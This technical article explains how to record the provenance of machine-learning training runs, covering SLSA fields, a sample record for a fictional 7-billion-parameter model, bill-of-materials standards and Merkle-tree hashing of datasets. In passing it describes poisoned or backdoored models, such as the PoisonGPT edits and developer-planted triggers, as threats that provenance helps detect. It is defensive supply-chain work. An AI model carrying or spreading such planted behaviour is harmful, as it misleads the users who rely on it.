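# Provenance records for machine learning models: what to record about training, and how to use it to find undertrained, poisoned and faulty models

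## What a provenance record is and why models need one

A provenance record lists what went into an artifact and describes how it was made. An artifact here is any stored data that a computing process takes in or puts out, such as a dataset, a program, a packaged software environment or a machine learning model. Security engineers first developed these records for ordinary software, so that people who download a program can find out which source code it came from and which system compiled it. Since 2023, Google and several industry groups have worked on extending them to machine learning, where a record describes the data, code, settings, software libraries and machines used in a training run.

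Models need provenance records because users receive them as files of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sometimes with code attached. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), points out that nobody can read those weights and predict what the model will do. An engineer with enough patience can recover the logic of a compiled program, but can mostly only study a model by running it, and any set of tests covers a small fraction of the possible inputs.

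Testing a model is also a poor way to learn its history. A disappointing score might come from a training run that stopped early, bad data, an arithmetic bug in the training library, or a model too small for the task, and the file looks much the same in all four cases. Deliberate changes can be even harder to notice. In a proof-of-concept attack called PoisonGPT, researchers made small, targeted edits to a popular model so that it spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name for others to download.

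### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. For example, SHA-256, a common method, gives a file containing only the word "hello" a digest of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h changes the digest to one beginning 185f8db3. A model of several hundred gigabytes also gets a 64-character digest, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same digest.

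The developer now signs the digest with a secret key, which produces a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact digest. To make an attestation, the developer writes a statement about the file, such as "the file with digest 2cf24dba… came from running program P on dataset D", and signs the whole statement.

A user who downloads the file recomputes the digest and checks the signature. If someone swapped the file in transit, the digests differ. If someone edited the dataset's name in the statement, the signature check fails. Both checks still pass if the developer lied about the dataset.

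*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, takes that last case as given and recommends working with it. Users first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then believe the content. Everything else in the subject depends on the modest guarantee this provides: if the statement later turns out to be false, everyone can see who signed it, and users can trust that signer less in future.

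### Training as a build

In software engineering, a build turns source code into something a computer can run. Chaudhuri and colleagues define it more broadly, as any process that turns input artifacts, plus some parameters, into output artifacts. Training fits that definition because it turns the developer's code, the datasets and the training framework (the library, such as PyTorch or JAX, that does the arithmetic) into a model. Engineers call the ready-made components used in a build "dependencies". By analogy, a dataset is a dependency, as is a base model (an already trained model from which the developer makes a new one), and the finished model is the package that the developer publishes.

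The definition also covers steps that few people would call training. Cleaning a dataset is a build whose output is another dataset. Quantization, which shrinks a finished model by storing its weights at lower precision, is also a build. Each step creates a new artifact, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want a record for each one, linked to the records of its inputs. The record for a model that reads X-rays might be the last in a chain of several, most of them written by other organisations.

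The analogy with software is useful because software engineers already have tools for dealing with attacks and with honest mistakes that spread. In 2020, intruders got into the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and used it to open back doors in thousands of companies and in the US government. Log4Shell, by contrast, was an accidental flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The library sat as many as twelve layers down in the dependencies of other software, so fixing the flaw meant updating one layer after another. A contaminated dataset or a faulty training framework could spread through models in the same way.

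The analogy with software is close enough to justify borrowing the tools, but Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in important ways. Programmers keep code under version control, whereas people clean, copy and extend datasets without giving them a new version number, so a dataset's name may not identify its contents. A colleague can review a change to a program but cannot read a training set. Software builds usually follow a script on one hosted system, while training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, on specialised hardware that is hard to isolate. Because training is expensive to restart, many libraries let engineers add new data or code to a job that is already running, and a record written at the start would miss these changes.

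Another difference is that a competent reader can usually predict a good deal about what a program will do from its source code, but much less about what a model will do from its training script and list of datasets. So even a perfect record of a training run explains less about the model than an equally complete build record explains about a compiled program.

### Four documents and three kinds of claim

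Four documents commonly accompany a model, and people tend to run them together.

| Document | What a user learns from it | Who usually writes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who released these exact bytes | The publisher | How the model came to exist |
| Provenance record | Which process and which inputs produced the model | Ideally the system that ran the training | Whether the process and inputs were any good |
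| AI bill of materials | Which datasets, libraries and base models are in it | The developer, or a tool that scans for components | How the developer combined them |
| Model card | The model's purpose, training and intended uses, in the developer's words | The developer | Whether the description is accurate |

The provenance record overlaps most with the bill of materials. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a bill of materials covers what is in an artifact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made. In a footnote, they doubt that the industry needs a special bill of materials for machine learning, since a provenance record could hold the supply-chain facts and a model card the rest, but they say their view might change.

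The record format they favour gives a good reason for it to change. That format is part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording and protecting the way people build software. SLSA's FAQ describes its provenance as coarse-grained. The list of dependencies is complete only on a "best-effort basis", and the format does not require a version or a licence for each entry. Someone looking for every model trained with one faulty release of a library needs the version. By 2025 Maruseac, who co-wrote the white paper, had moved towards combining different kinds of record. A conference abstract (Maruseac, 2025) proposed merging signatures, model cards, SLSA records and AI bills of materials, and searching the combined records for models trained on a poisoned dataset.

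CoSAI classifies claims about models by what the signer asserts rather than by the type of document. In an integrity claim, identity A attests that model X has a given digest. In a provenance claim, A attests that process P generated X from inputs I. In a property claim, which is more open-ended, A attests that X has some property, such as a benchmark score. Integrity and provenance claims are standard in ordinary software. CoSAI adds property claims because machine learning systems are complex enough that users also need help understanding how they behave.

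This division is the more useful one for people using the records. Suppose a developer planned 100,000 training steps and the job crashed at 60,000. The step count is part of a provenance claim, and the model's weak benchmark score is a property claim. A buyer checking whether the model is undertrained would want both, because a low score has many possible causes and a short run sometimes does no harm. Provenance claims alone are enough to find models built with a faulty framework. CoSAI also warns producers that the signature itself does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

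### SLSA and its Build Levels

SLSA grew out of an internal Google system that stops any single employee from putting unapproved code into production. Google published a general version in 2021 and later gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The project compares a bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food packet, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the list believable.

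The Build Track, the part that concerns training, grades how hard it would be to fake a record. Its levels translate roughly to machine learning as follows.

At Build Level 1, the build platform (the system that runs the job) automatically generates a record, but the record may be incomplete or unsigned. SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". It still helps clear up honest confusion, such as when a team can't remember which version of its code produced last spring's model.

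At Build Level 2, the job runs on a hosted platform, which writes and signs the record itself. A researcher can no longer edit the record afterwards without detection. Faking it takes a deliberate attack, but SLSA says the attack may be easy, so the level mostly deters people who could be fired or face legal consequences.

Build Level 3 requires a hardened platform, on which one job cannot influence another and the steps that the user controls cannot reach the signing key. In a training run, this means that malicious code inside the training script could not sign a false record of its own run. SLSA's Level 3 is intended for most software releases. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, reports that the software company SAS Institute made it the target for most of its own releases, which required significant investment in its platform. The level is harder to reach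 for models. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that training runs are too long, too resource-intensive and too hard to isolate for the higher levels to be easily achieved.

The latest version as of late November 2026 is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025. It added a Source Track, which covers writing and reviewing code, and stayed compatible with version 1.1. SLSA's *Current activities* lists two more tracks in draft, one for the build environment and one for dependencies. The dependency track could matter a great deal for models, which rely heavily on other people's data and weights.

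SLSA explicitly does not cover code quality or producers who intend harm. By extension, a Level 3 record can describe a badly designed training run with complete accuracy. A developer can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, run the whole job on a hardened platform and receive a valid record. SLSA's own example of a malicious product is SpySheriff, malware sold as protection against spyware. SLSA suggests that a record for open source software at least makes the bad code public, but it offers no remedy for closed software, and many commercial models are closed. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) also warns that signatures and provenance for models cannot rule out malicious intent by the developer.

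A SLSA level also applies only to a single build, not to its dependencies. If a developer fine-tunes a base model of unknown origin on a Level 3 platform, the result is still a Level 3 artifact. This is deliberate, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every upstream supplier had reached it first. A user who cares about the base model has to ask for its record separately.

### The October 2023 proposal

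The best-known proposal for applying all this to models appeared in October 2023 on Google's security blog. According to Security Boulevard's *AI needs transparency* (2023), Mihai Maruseac, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato wrote the post. They start from the questions that people already ask about software (who published it, from what source code, with which dependencies, and could someone have tampered with it?) and ask the same questions about the free models on the internet. They write that inspecting a model is not enough to find out whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it, so users need to know how the developer made it.

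They propose both signing models and recording their provenance. Signing a model after training assures users that they have the file the trainer uploaded, and makes swaps like PoisonGPT detectable. It does not help if the attacker got in earlier, through the source code or the training process, so they also propose SLSA provenance. "Our vision", they write, is to add details specific to machine learning to the SLSA record, so that users could more easily "spot an undertrained model or one trained on bad data". These two uses are hopes, since no standard form of such a record existed yet. The post does not define "undertrained", list the information that would expose bad data, or report any trial. It describes a third use more confidently. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a training framework, users "can quickly identify which models need to be retrained", which saves money. The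 post reports no trial of this either, but the claim is easier to believe because it requires only that the records include the framework and its version, and that somebody keep them searchable.

The post is slightly inconsistent about how much work remains. It says SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, because training is a build and the existing rules apply. A few lines later it says SLSA needs more work before it is fully useful for models, particularly in how it describes datasets and pretrained models. Spotting bad data would depend on tracing those dependencies. The existing platforms the post recommends suit training that needs no GPUs or other accelerators, and the accompanying provenance tool was experimental and meant for smaller models.

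Later documents from the same circle keep this goal but postpone it. The 2024 white paper still listed "What information should model and data provenance contain?" among its open questions. Google (2025) announced the first stable release of its model-signing library in April and listed fully tamper-proof records of a model's metadata as a future goal. In September 2025, CoSAI also left support for signed provenance to future releases of the library.

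## What the record of a training run should contain

SLSA defines the structure of a provenance record but doesn't specify what to record about machine learning. Its developers had compiled software in mind, so the format has fields for source code, settings and dependencies but none for a learning rate or the number of training steps. Anyone recording a training run has to use the existing fields where they fit and add new ones for the rest.

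### The SLSA fields, applied to training

A record is a JSON text file, which stores data as named fields. The `subject` field lists the artifacts that the job produced, with their digests. A large model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes). CoSAI recommends signing one list of digests for the whole collection. The signing tool can also compute a single root digest from that list, which can identify the whole model in a SLSA record. The subject should be the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) that the developer publishes, which is not always the last one.

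`buildType` holds an address that identifies the kind of job. According to SLSA, the address should lead to a page that describes the job, defines its parameters, explains how to start it and gives a complete example. For training, this page should define terms such as "step", because some training code processes several small batches before it updates the weights, and a developer might count either the batches or the updates as steps.

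The next field, `externalParameters`, holds the settings supplied by the person who started the job. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so whoever checks the record has to compare them with the values they expected. In a training run they include the code repository and version, the configuration file, the names of the datasets and anything typed on the command line. The record should also include the time limit, because a training job that runs out of time may leave a working checkpoint, which somebody may then publish. SLSA advises leaving out settings that do not affect the result and gives a deadline as an example, but that example suits compile jobs, which produce nothing useful if they run out of time.

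`internalParameters` holds the settings that the platform chose. They are optional, and nobody needs to verify them because users of the record already trust the platform. Examples are the driver version and, if the platform picked it, the type of accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic). If the researcher asked for 64 GPUs, that number is an external parameter. Under SLSA, the internal settings are mainly for debugging and incident response.

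The external parameters record what the user asked for, and `resolvedDependencies` records what the job actually fetched. In SLSA's example, a user asks for a branch of a code repository, and the dependency entry gives the exact commit, or saved version, that the branch pointed to at the time. Datasets also need exact versions, since "the latest web text" could refer to different data in March and June. For a training run, the list should cover the code, the configuration file, the container image (a packaged software environment), the training framework, the tokenizer, every dataset, and any base model or earlier checkpoint the run started from. Each entry can carry a name, an address, a digest and free-form annotations. The list has no order, so the configuration file has to show when the run used each dataset, for example if the developer used one for most of the run and switched to another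 at the end.

The `builder` field identifies the build platform, which users trust to have run the job and filled in the record correctly. The platform's documentation should state its claimed SLSA level and name any fields that the user's process fills in without the platform checking them. The step count is usually one of these fields, because the user's training script does the counting. Unless the platform counts steps independently, the number of completed steps is only the user's claim, even though the platform signed the record.

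`metadata` contains an identifier for the run and its start and finish times, all optional. The times give a rough check on the step count, since a two-day run cannot do a month's work on the same machines. Long runs often crash and restart. In SLSA, each build is an independent process, so it is natural to create one record per restart and list the previous checkpoint as a dependency.

Finally, `byproducts` lists files that are not the product but might help an investigator later, such as logs. SLSA suggests listing only files that are likely to be useful and hard to reproduce, rather than every intermediate file. Unlike a compiler's temporary files, some training checkpoints meet this standard, because reproducing one could take weeks of computation. The loss log, which tracks the model's error during training, also meets it.

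### Listing hyperparameters or recording a file's digest

Hyperparameters are settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), the batch size and the number of steps. A large run can have hundreds. The developer can list each one as an external parameter, or keep them all in a configuration file and record the file's digest.

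SLSA recommends keeping settings in a file rather than passing them as external parameters, because a checker has to verify every external parameter, and long lists make checking slow and fragile. In SLSA's example, compiler flags are stored with the source code, so checking the code's digest also checks the flags.

A digest does not reveal the settings in the file, so a buyer with only the record cannot tell whether the developer planned 100,000 steps or 10,000. The buyer needs the file itself, which the developer of a closed model may refuse to share. Digests also make searching harder, because a company that wants to find every model trained with a particular setting has to obtain and open every file.

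Configuration files are usually small, so the developer can record a file's digest and also embed a copy. A SLSA dependency entry has an optional `content` field that can hold the file, encoded as text. A developer who considers the hyperparameters a trade secret can leave the copy out and show it only to certain customers, who can still check it against the digest.

Researchers often override one or two configuration values on the command line when they start a job. The record has to list those overrides as external parameters, or the configuration digest will misrepresent the settings used in the run. If the researcher's own computer assembles the final configuration and sends it to the platform, the platform cannot determine where the settings came from. SLSA's preferred solution is for the platform to read the configuration directly from version control. Otherwise, the platform can record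 the digest of what it received, and the developer can link that digest to version control with a separate attestation. According to SLSA, this link is difficult to secure because the assembly usually happens on an untrusted workstation.

### An example record

Suppose a company, Heron, trains a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Heron plans 100,000 steps and uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve over those steps. The job hits a 40-hour time limit after 20,000 steps, and Heron publishes the last checkpoint. The record below omits two lines that identify the format and shortens the digests and addresses.

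```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "heron-7b", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41d0…" } }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "heron.example/pretraining/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "git.heron.example/pretrain",
        "ref": "refs/tags/run-12",
        "config": "configs/heron-7b.yaml",
        "accelerators": "64",
        "timeLimitHours": "40"
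      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "acceleratorType": "H100",
        "driver": "580.95"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be07a…" } },
        { "name": "config", "digest": { "sha256": "e0d913…" },
          "content": "bW9kZWw6…" },
        { "name": "container", "digest": { "sha256": "51fa2c…" } },
        { "uri": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.1",
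          "digest": { "sha256": "b83e64…" } },
        { "name": "web-mix-v3", "digest": { "sha256": "77d2f5…" },
          "annotations": { "role": "training data" } }
      ],
      "heron_plan": {
        "parameters": 7000000000,
        "sequenceLength": 4096,
        "sequencesPerStep": 1024,
        "steps": 100000,
        "learningRateSchedule": "cosine"
      }
    },
    "runDetails": {
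      "builder": { "id": "heron.example/trainer/hosted" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-12-a",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-01T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-03T00:00:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "loss.csv", "digest": { "sha256": "0a6be8…" } }
      ],
      "heron_outcome": {
        "stepsCompleted": 20000,
        "stopReason": "time limit"
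      }
    }
  }
}
```

The two blocks whose names begin with `heron_` are additions to the standard SLSA fields. SLSA allows anyone to add fields, whose names should start with the vendor's name and an underscore. Standard field names never contain an underscore, so readers can easily spot the additions. `heron_plan` repeats a few values from the configuration file so that a search tool can find them without decoding the file. The platform should copy those values automatically, since an engineer retyping them may make a mistake.

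Several smaller parts are also Heron's own choices. SLSA supplies the `externalParameters` field, but the names inside it are defined by the build type, which Heron wrote. Heron also added the "role" annotation on the dataset. Without it, a program reading the list has no agreed way to tell a training set from a container image.

`heron_outcome` records how far a training run got. This fills the largest gap in the SLSA format, which has standard fields for what went into a job, when it ran and what came out, but none for how much of it was completed. Ordinary software rarely needs such a field because an interrupted compilation does not leave a working program, but a training run that stops a fifth of the way through can leave a model that loads, answers questions and looks finished.

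Standard tools that follow SLSA ignore fields they do not recognise, so a generic checker would pass Heron's record without looking at the step count, which is an invented field. The checker should still reject anything unexpected in `externalParameters`. SLSA also advises that deleting an invented field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. A buyer who rejects any record that lists fewer than 95,000 completed steps would go against this advice, because a developer could pass by deleting the count. The buyer should accept a model only if the count is present and is at least 95,000.

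### The minimum for each use

Heron's record contains more information than any single use needs. The table lists the minimum that each of the three uses from the 2023 proposal seems to require.

| Use | Minimum facts | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an undertrained model | Model size; amount of data per step; steps planned and completed; learning-rate schedule; loss log | Invented fields or the configuration file; `byproducts` for the log |
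| Spotting bad data | Version and digest of every dataset; its source and cleaning steps; its share of the training mix | `resolvedDependencies`; the dataset's own provenance record; the configuration file |
| Finding models affected by a framework fault | Exact versions and digests of the framework, compiler and container; accelerator and driver; any settings that trigger the fault | `resolvedDependencies`; `internalParameters`; the configuration file |

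All three uses also need the digest of any base model, because a fine-tuned model can inherit its base's problems. The record should include the accelerator and compiler because some framework faults may affect only certain hardware. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention bugs in a mathematical operation and bugs in the way a framework compiles a model's code for particular hardware. If a fault affects only one type of chip and the records don't name the chip, engineers would retrain sound models too.

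Detecting undertraining depends most on invented fields. The facts needed to detect framework faults fit the standard fields well, which helps explain why the 2023 proposal expresses more confidence in that use. There is a suitable field for detecting bad data, but its guarantee is weak.

### Complete settings, best-effort data

At Build Level 3, the list of external parameters must be complete, meaning outsiders have no other way to influence the job. The dependency list, which includes datasets, only has to be complete on a best-effort basis. A Level 3 record therefore gives firm assurance about the settings but much weaker assurance about the data.

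Suppose a line in a training script downloads an extra 50 gigabytes of text from a website. The record lists the repository and the commit, so the parameters are complete. The platform does not detect the download, so the dependency list omits it. The record can still qualify for Level 3. Someone who reads the script will find the download, but will not learn what the website served on the day of the run.

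The rule on parameters is also harder for training to satisfy than it looks, because a Level 3 platform would have to block or record any data or code that engineers add mid-run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises a similar problem. People rate a model's answers and the ratings alter its weights, so the raters influence the build from outside. Chaudhuri and colleagues want provenance to cover this step too. A tidy solution is to save each round of ratings as a dataset and train on it in a separate job with its own record.

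A platform could also narrow the gap by requiring users to name each dataset by its digest when they start a job. The digest would then be an external parameter, so the completeness rule would cover it. The platform would still have to stop the script from fetching anything else, which is difficult because training is hard to isolate.

Empty fields are also ambiguous. SLSA's rules treat a missing field, a null value and an empty list as equivalent, so if a record lists no base model, a reader cannot tell whether the developer started from scratch, has forgotten which model it used, or would rather not say. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a better convention in July 2026 with partners including agencies in 13 other countries. Its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* says that authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately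 withheld. A training record could do the same in an annotation, and a buyer would probably react quite differently to the two answers.

### What other lists include

SLSA's fields are general, so several groups have written lists of facts specific to machine learning. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, give one of the most compact. They propose six training claims, each in a signed statement tied to the model's digest:

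- data lineage, meaning dataset identifiers, versions or digests, and the policy for sampling from them
- code lineage, meaning training scripts, configuration and commits
- a snapshot of the software environment, including the container's digest and the versions of critical libraries
- a hashed summary of the hyperparameters, including the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds
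- the accelerator type and the driver and toolchain versions, also hashed
- run metadata, meaning start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the digests of the outputs

This list maps almost directly onto the SLSA fields. The sampling policy is a useful addition, because a small dataset can have a large influence if the developer repeats it many times. Hashing the hyperparameters protects trade secrets and allows a later check, but it is a more doubtful choice because someone looking for an undertrained model would see only a digest. The list also has no explicit entry for planned steps, completed steps or a base model, although Tan and colleagues describe a workflow that fine-tunes one. Their four-page position paper proposes tests for a system that would use the claims, but reports no results.

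Google's internal catalogue records much less. As Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, the entry for a model contains its name, a globally unique version identifier, creation and update dates, format, location, size, owner, schema, documentation and SHA-256 digest. A dataset's entry has the same fields, except that it has a classification of the contents instead of the size. Neither entry covers hyperparameters, steps or frameworks, because the catalogue is meant to give every version of every model and dataset a stable identity. Google's loading libraries use the identifiers to link each training job to the exact versions it used. These links hold most of the provenance and would be unreliable without the identifiers.

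Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) give a much longer list in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, because they want records that help people understand a model's behaviour. For data, they include who collected it and when, whether it is real or synthetic, why the developer included or excluded items, who labelled it, and who carried out each cleaning step. For models, they include any pretraining history, the hyperparameters, execution logs and the software environment.

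They tried this on a linear regression, a model that fits a straight line to data. Working from the saved record, they removed the empty data points, standardised the inputs and recalculated the line in Excel, which gave the same function as the original code. A 7-billion-parameter model is too large to rebuild in a spreadsheet, but asking whether a stranger could repeat the run from the record alone is still a good test of completeness. Rebuilding is also one of the two stated purposes of SLSA's format.

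### Bills of materials and official lists

Bills of materials offer a more established set of fields. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Koch (2026) notes in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that both now have extensions for models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance.

The software security foundation OWASP runs the CycloneDX project. The standards body Ecma International published version 1.7 in December 2025 as the *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). It covers machine learning models and "formulation", a description of how a component was made, which overlaps directly with SLSA provenance. In March 2026 the project released OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026). OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* lists a larger revision for release in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

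CycloneDX represents a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a model card attached. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping for the scoring tool sbomqs, puts training techniques under the card's model parameters and lists each training dataset as a separate component of type "data". SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added AI and dataset profiles. These include a hyperparameter field, a free-text field about training and a "trained on" relationship that links a model to a dataset. This relationship provides the label that Heron had to invent for its training data.

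In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, divided into seven groups. The group for models has 13 elements, including a digest, a licence, the training techniques, and a description that can cover the model's ancestry. The group for datasets has 10, including a digest and a provenance entry for sources, collection methods, cleaning and labelling.

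This list is good for tracing data but weaker for the other two uses. It gives hyperparameters as an example of a model property but has no entry for training steps or tokens. Under training properties, a developer could write "supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization" even if one of those stages had stopped early. The list also has no element for the training framework. Development frameworks appear only as an example of what the model description might mention, and the infrastructure group covers the software and hardware needed to run the finished system. A company could therefore follow the whole list without recording which framework version it used to train its model.

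The G7 elements supplement the general elements for all software, which CISA and its partners updated two months later. That update applies to AI software but adds no elements for it. It also allows authors to leave out files that are not code, which a developer could read as permission to omit datasets.

The G7 list is voluntary, although the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group notes that some jurisdictions may already require certain elements by law. Annex XI of the EU AI Act sets out the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep and give to the authorities on request. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, and the computation, time and energy used in training. It also covers the type, origin, cleaning and filtering of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained and selected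 them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act's list is more useful than the G7's for spotting an undertrained model. Computation, parameter count and number of data points together give a fair idea of how much training took place, although the Act does not require providers to state how much they had planned. Nor does it require a digest or a framework version, so the documentation describes a model without identifying an exact file. Ordinary users have no right to see this documentation, and companies that build on the model receive a shorter set that covers the training data but not the computation.

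| List | Training data | How far the run got | Training framework | Digest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Addresses and digests, best effort | Optional start and finish times | Best effort | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Versions or digests, sampling policy | Start and end times, checksum of logs | Versions of critical libraries | Yes |
| Google's catalogue, from Chaudhuri and colleagues | Identifier, digest and type of contents | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
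| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Digest, origin and processing | Nothing | An optional part of the description | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Type, origin, curation and quantity | Training time and computation | Nothing specific | No |

None of the five has an explicit entry for both planned and completed steps, the comparison that would most directly reveal Heron's unfinished run.

### Whether SLSA needs an extension

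In 2023 Google said that SLSA needed no special extension for machine learning, and in 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues added that provenance and a model card could together replace a special bill of materials. In a November 2023 Security Boulevard article, however, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam argued that SLSA might need to be extended or combined with a machine learning bill of materials. Matt Rose of ReversingLabs, another security company, objected that the data behind an AI system may be tainted even when its software is intact. In 2026 Tan and colleagues made the broader criticism that SLSA largely overlooks data lineage, how models change and how they behave in use.

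The criticisms about data lineage and the evolution of models are partly right. SLSA can express both by linking each record to the records of its inputs, but it does not require anyone to create those earlier records. It also does not define shared names for the relationships, so two companies could both follow the format and produce records that no single tool can compare. A record made during training cannot describe how the model behaves after release, so separate statements about test results or incidents are better suited to that.

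Google's position is weakest on model cards. Developers usually write them as free text, without a fixed set of fields, and often leave them unsigned. CoSAI points out that a developer can sign a card to bind it to its model, which would make tampering detectable, but signed free text is still difficult to search. A company that needs to find which of its 4,000 models were trained with a particular release of a framework will want the version in a named field.

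In practice the two camps recommend fairly similar arrangements. Tan and colleagues would put claims about training in in-toto attestations, the signed wrapper that SLSA uses. They would put claims about using the finished model safely in a CycloneDX bill of materials, covering the file format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions the model needs. Koch would also use both kinds of document, but warns that neither proves a system is safe or meets its requirements. Maruseac later proposed a similar approach, merging several types of record.

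A shared build type for training would probably solve most of the remaining problems. SLSA lets anyone publish a build type and submit it to an index. The build type's page could define a training step, require the planned and completed counts, and fix labels for datasets and base models, without changing SLSA. Critics would then have most of the fields they want, and Google would be right that the format needs no extension. In January 2025, however, Google was still directing model makers to general SLSA workflows on GitHub and Google Cloud. Until several developers adopt the same build type, a tool that looks for Heron's `stepsCompleted` will miss the same number in a competitor's record if the competitor gave it another name.

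## How to identify the training data

Heron's record identifies its training data by the name `web-mix-v3` and a digest. It needs the digest because people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without renaming it.

Version numbers help only if people change them when the data changes, and some conventions recommend against this. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published by the industry consortium MLCommons, defines a widely used format for describing datasets. It has special rules for "live" datasets, whose contents keep growing. For example, if a publisher keeps share prices in one file per year and adds new prices to the current file every day, the specification recommends leaving the version number alone. This suits software that reads the files, because their structure stays the same, but in a training record, a correct name and version could refer to hundreds of different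 sets of data.

### Four levels of detail

Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) describe several ways to identify the training data. The simplest is to record only the dataset's address. The most detailed is to encode every example cryptographically, so that people can later test whether a particular example was in the data. They left the choice open because more detail makes a record larger and harder to produce. The table compares four levels of detail.

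| What the record holds | What a reader can find out later | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name or address | Which dataset the developer meant | Almost nothing |
| One digest of the whole dataset | Whether a given copy is identical to the one used | Reading all the data once |
| A digest of each file | Which files match, differ or are missing | The same reading, plus a list of digests |
| A Merkle tree over every example | Whether one exact example was in the dataset | The same reading, plus a digest for each example and an agreed way to store examples |

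A dataset's name is still useful for a first search. If someone reports a problem in a public dataset, a company can at least list the models that might have been trained on it.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for tracing the origin of media, recommends recording one digest for the whole dataset when the data fits in a single file. For larger collections, it suggests a list of addresses with a digest for each file. If one comma changes in a terabyte of text, the list can be used to find the file that changed, whereas a single digest would show only that the dataset is different.

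Heron can save a long list as a separate file and record that file's digest in the provenance record. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) similarly proposes extending an existing tool for signing models so that one signed list also covers datasets and related files.

### Proving that one example was included

A list of file digests does little to help a photographer find out whether a developer used her picture if the picture is in a large archive that she can't download. A Merkle tree solves this problem. It combines the digests of individual examples in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until only one digest, the root, remains.

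Take a dataset of four examples, A, B, C and D, and write H for the SHA-256 calculation:

```
hA  = H(A)      hB = H(B)      hC  = H(C)      hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA, hB)                hCD = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

The developer puts the root in the signed record. Suppose the photographer's picture is C. To prove that it was in the dataset, the developer sends her two digests, hD and hAB, and tells her where C sits in the tree. She then does three calculations:

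1. She computes hC from her own copy of the picture.
2. She combines hC with hD, which gives hCD.
3. She combines hAB with hCD, which gives the root.

If the photographer's result matches the root in the record, the picture was in the dataset, and she has confirmed this without seeing A, B or D. To fake the proof, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, which is infeasible.

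The proof stays short as the dataset grows. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying the suppliers of training data, gives the proof's length as log₂ n digests for a dataset of n examples. A billion examples therefore need only 30 digests, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Suppliers paid under such a scheme would have an interest in these proofs.

The developer also has to decide which parts of each example the tree covers. If it covers only the pictures, somebody could change a label from "dog" to "cat" without changing the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on audio models, therefore builds each entry from the recording's identifier, its label, the digest of the audio file and the digest of the features computed from it. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the result differs from the published one.

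Proving that an example was absent is harder. The developer can sort the digests before building the tree, then show the two adjacent digests that the missing one would fall between. This convinces a sceptic only if they can be sure that the developer sorted the whole list correctly. Both kinds of proof also work only for exact copies. If the developer shrank the photographer's picture before building the tree, its digest would be different and her search would find nothing.

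### How long hashing takes

The time needed to hash a dataset is its size divided by the hardware's hashing speed. Heron's planned training run was 100,000 steps, each using 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 419 billion tokens. If each token is about four bytes of text and the run uses each token once, the dataset is about 1.7 terabytes.

Hashing speed varies between processors, but at an illustrative one gigabyte per second, one processor core would hash the whole dataset in about 1,700 seconds, or 28 minutes. That is trivial compared with Heron's unfinished job, which occupied 64 GPUs for 40 hours.

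A 300-terabyte image collection would take the same core about three and a half days. A hundred cores could finish in 50 minutes if the storage system could supply the data fast enough. However, SHA-256 processes its input in order, so several cores cannot share the work on a single file. They can share the work if the developer computes a separate digest for each file or example, so the more detailed options can be faster.

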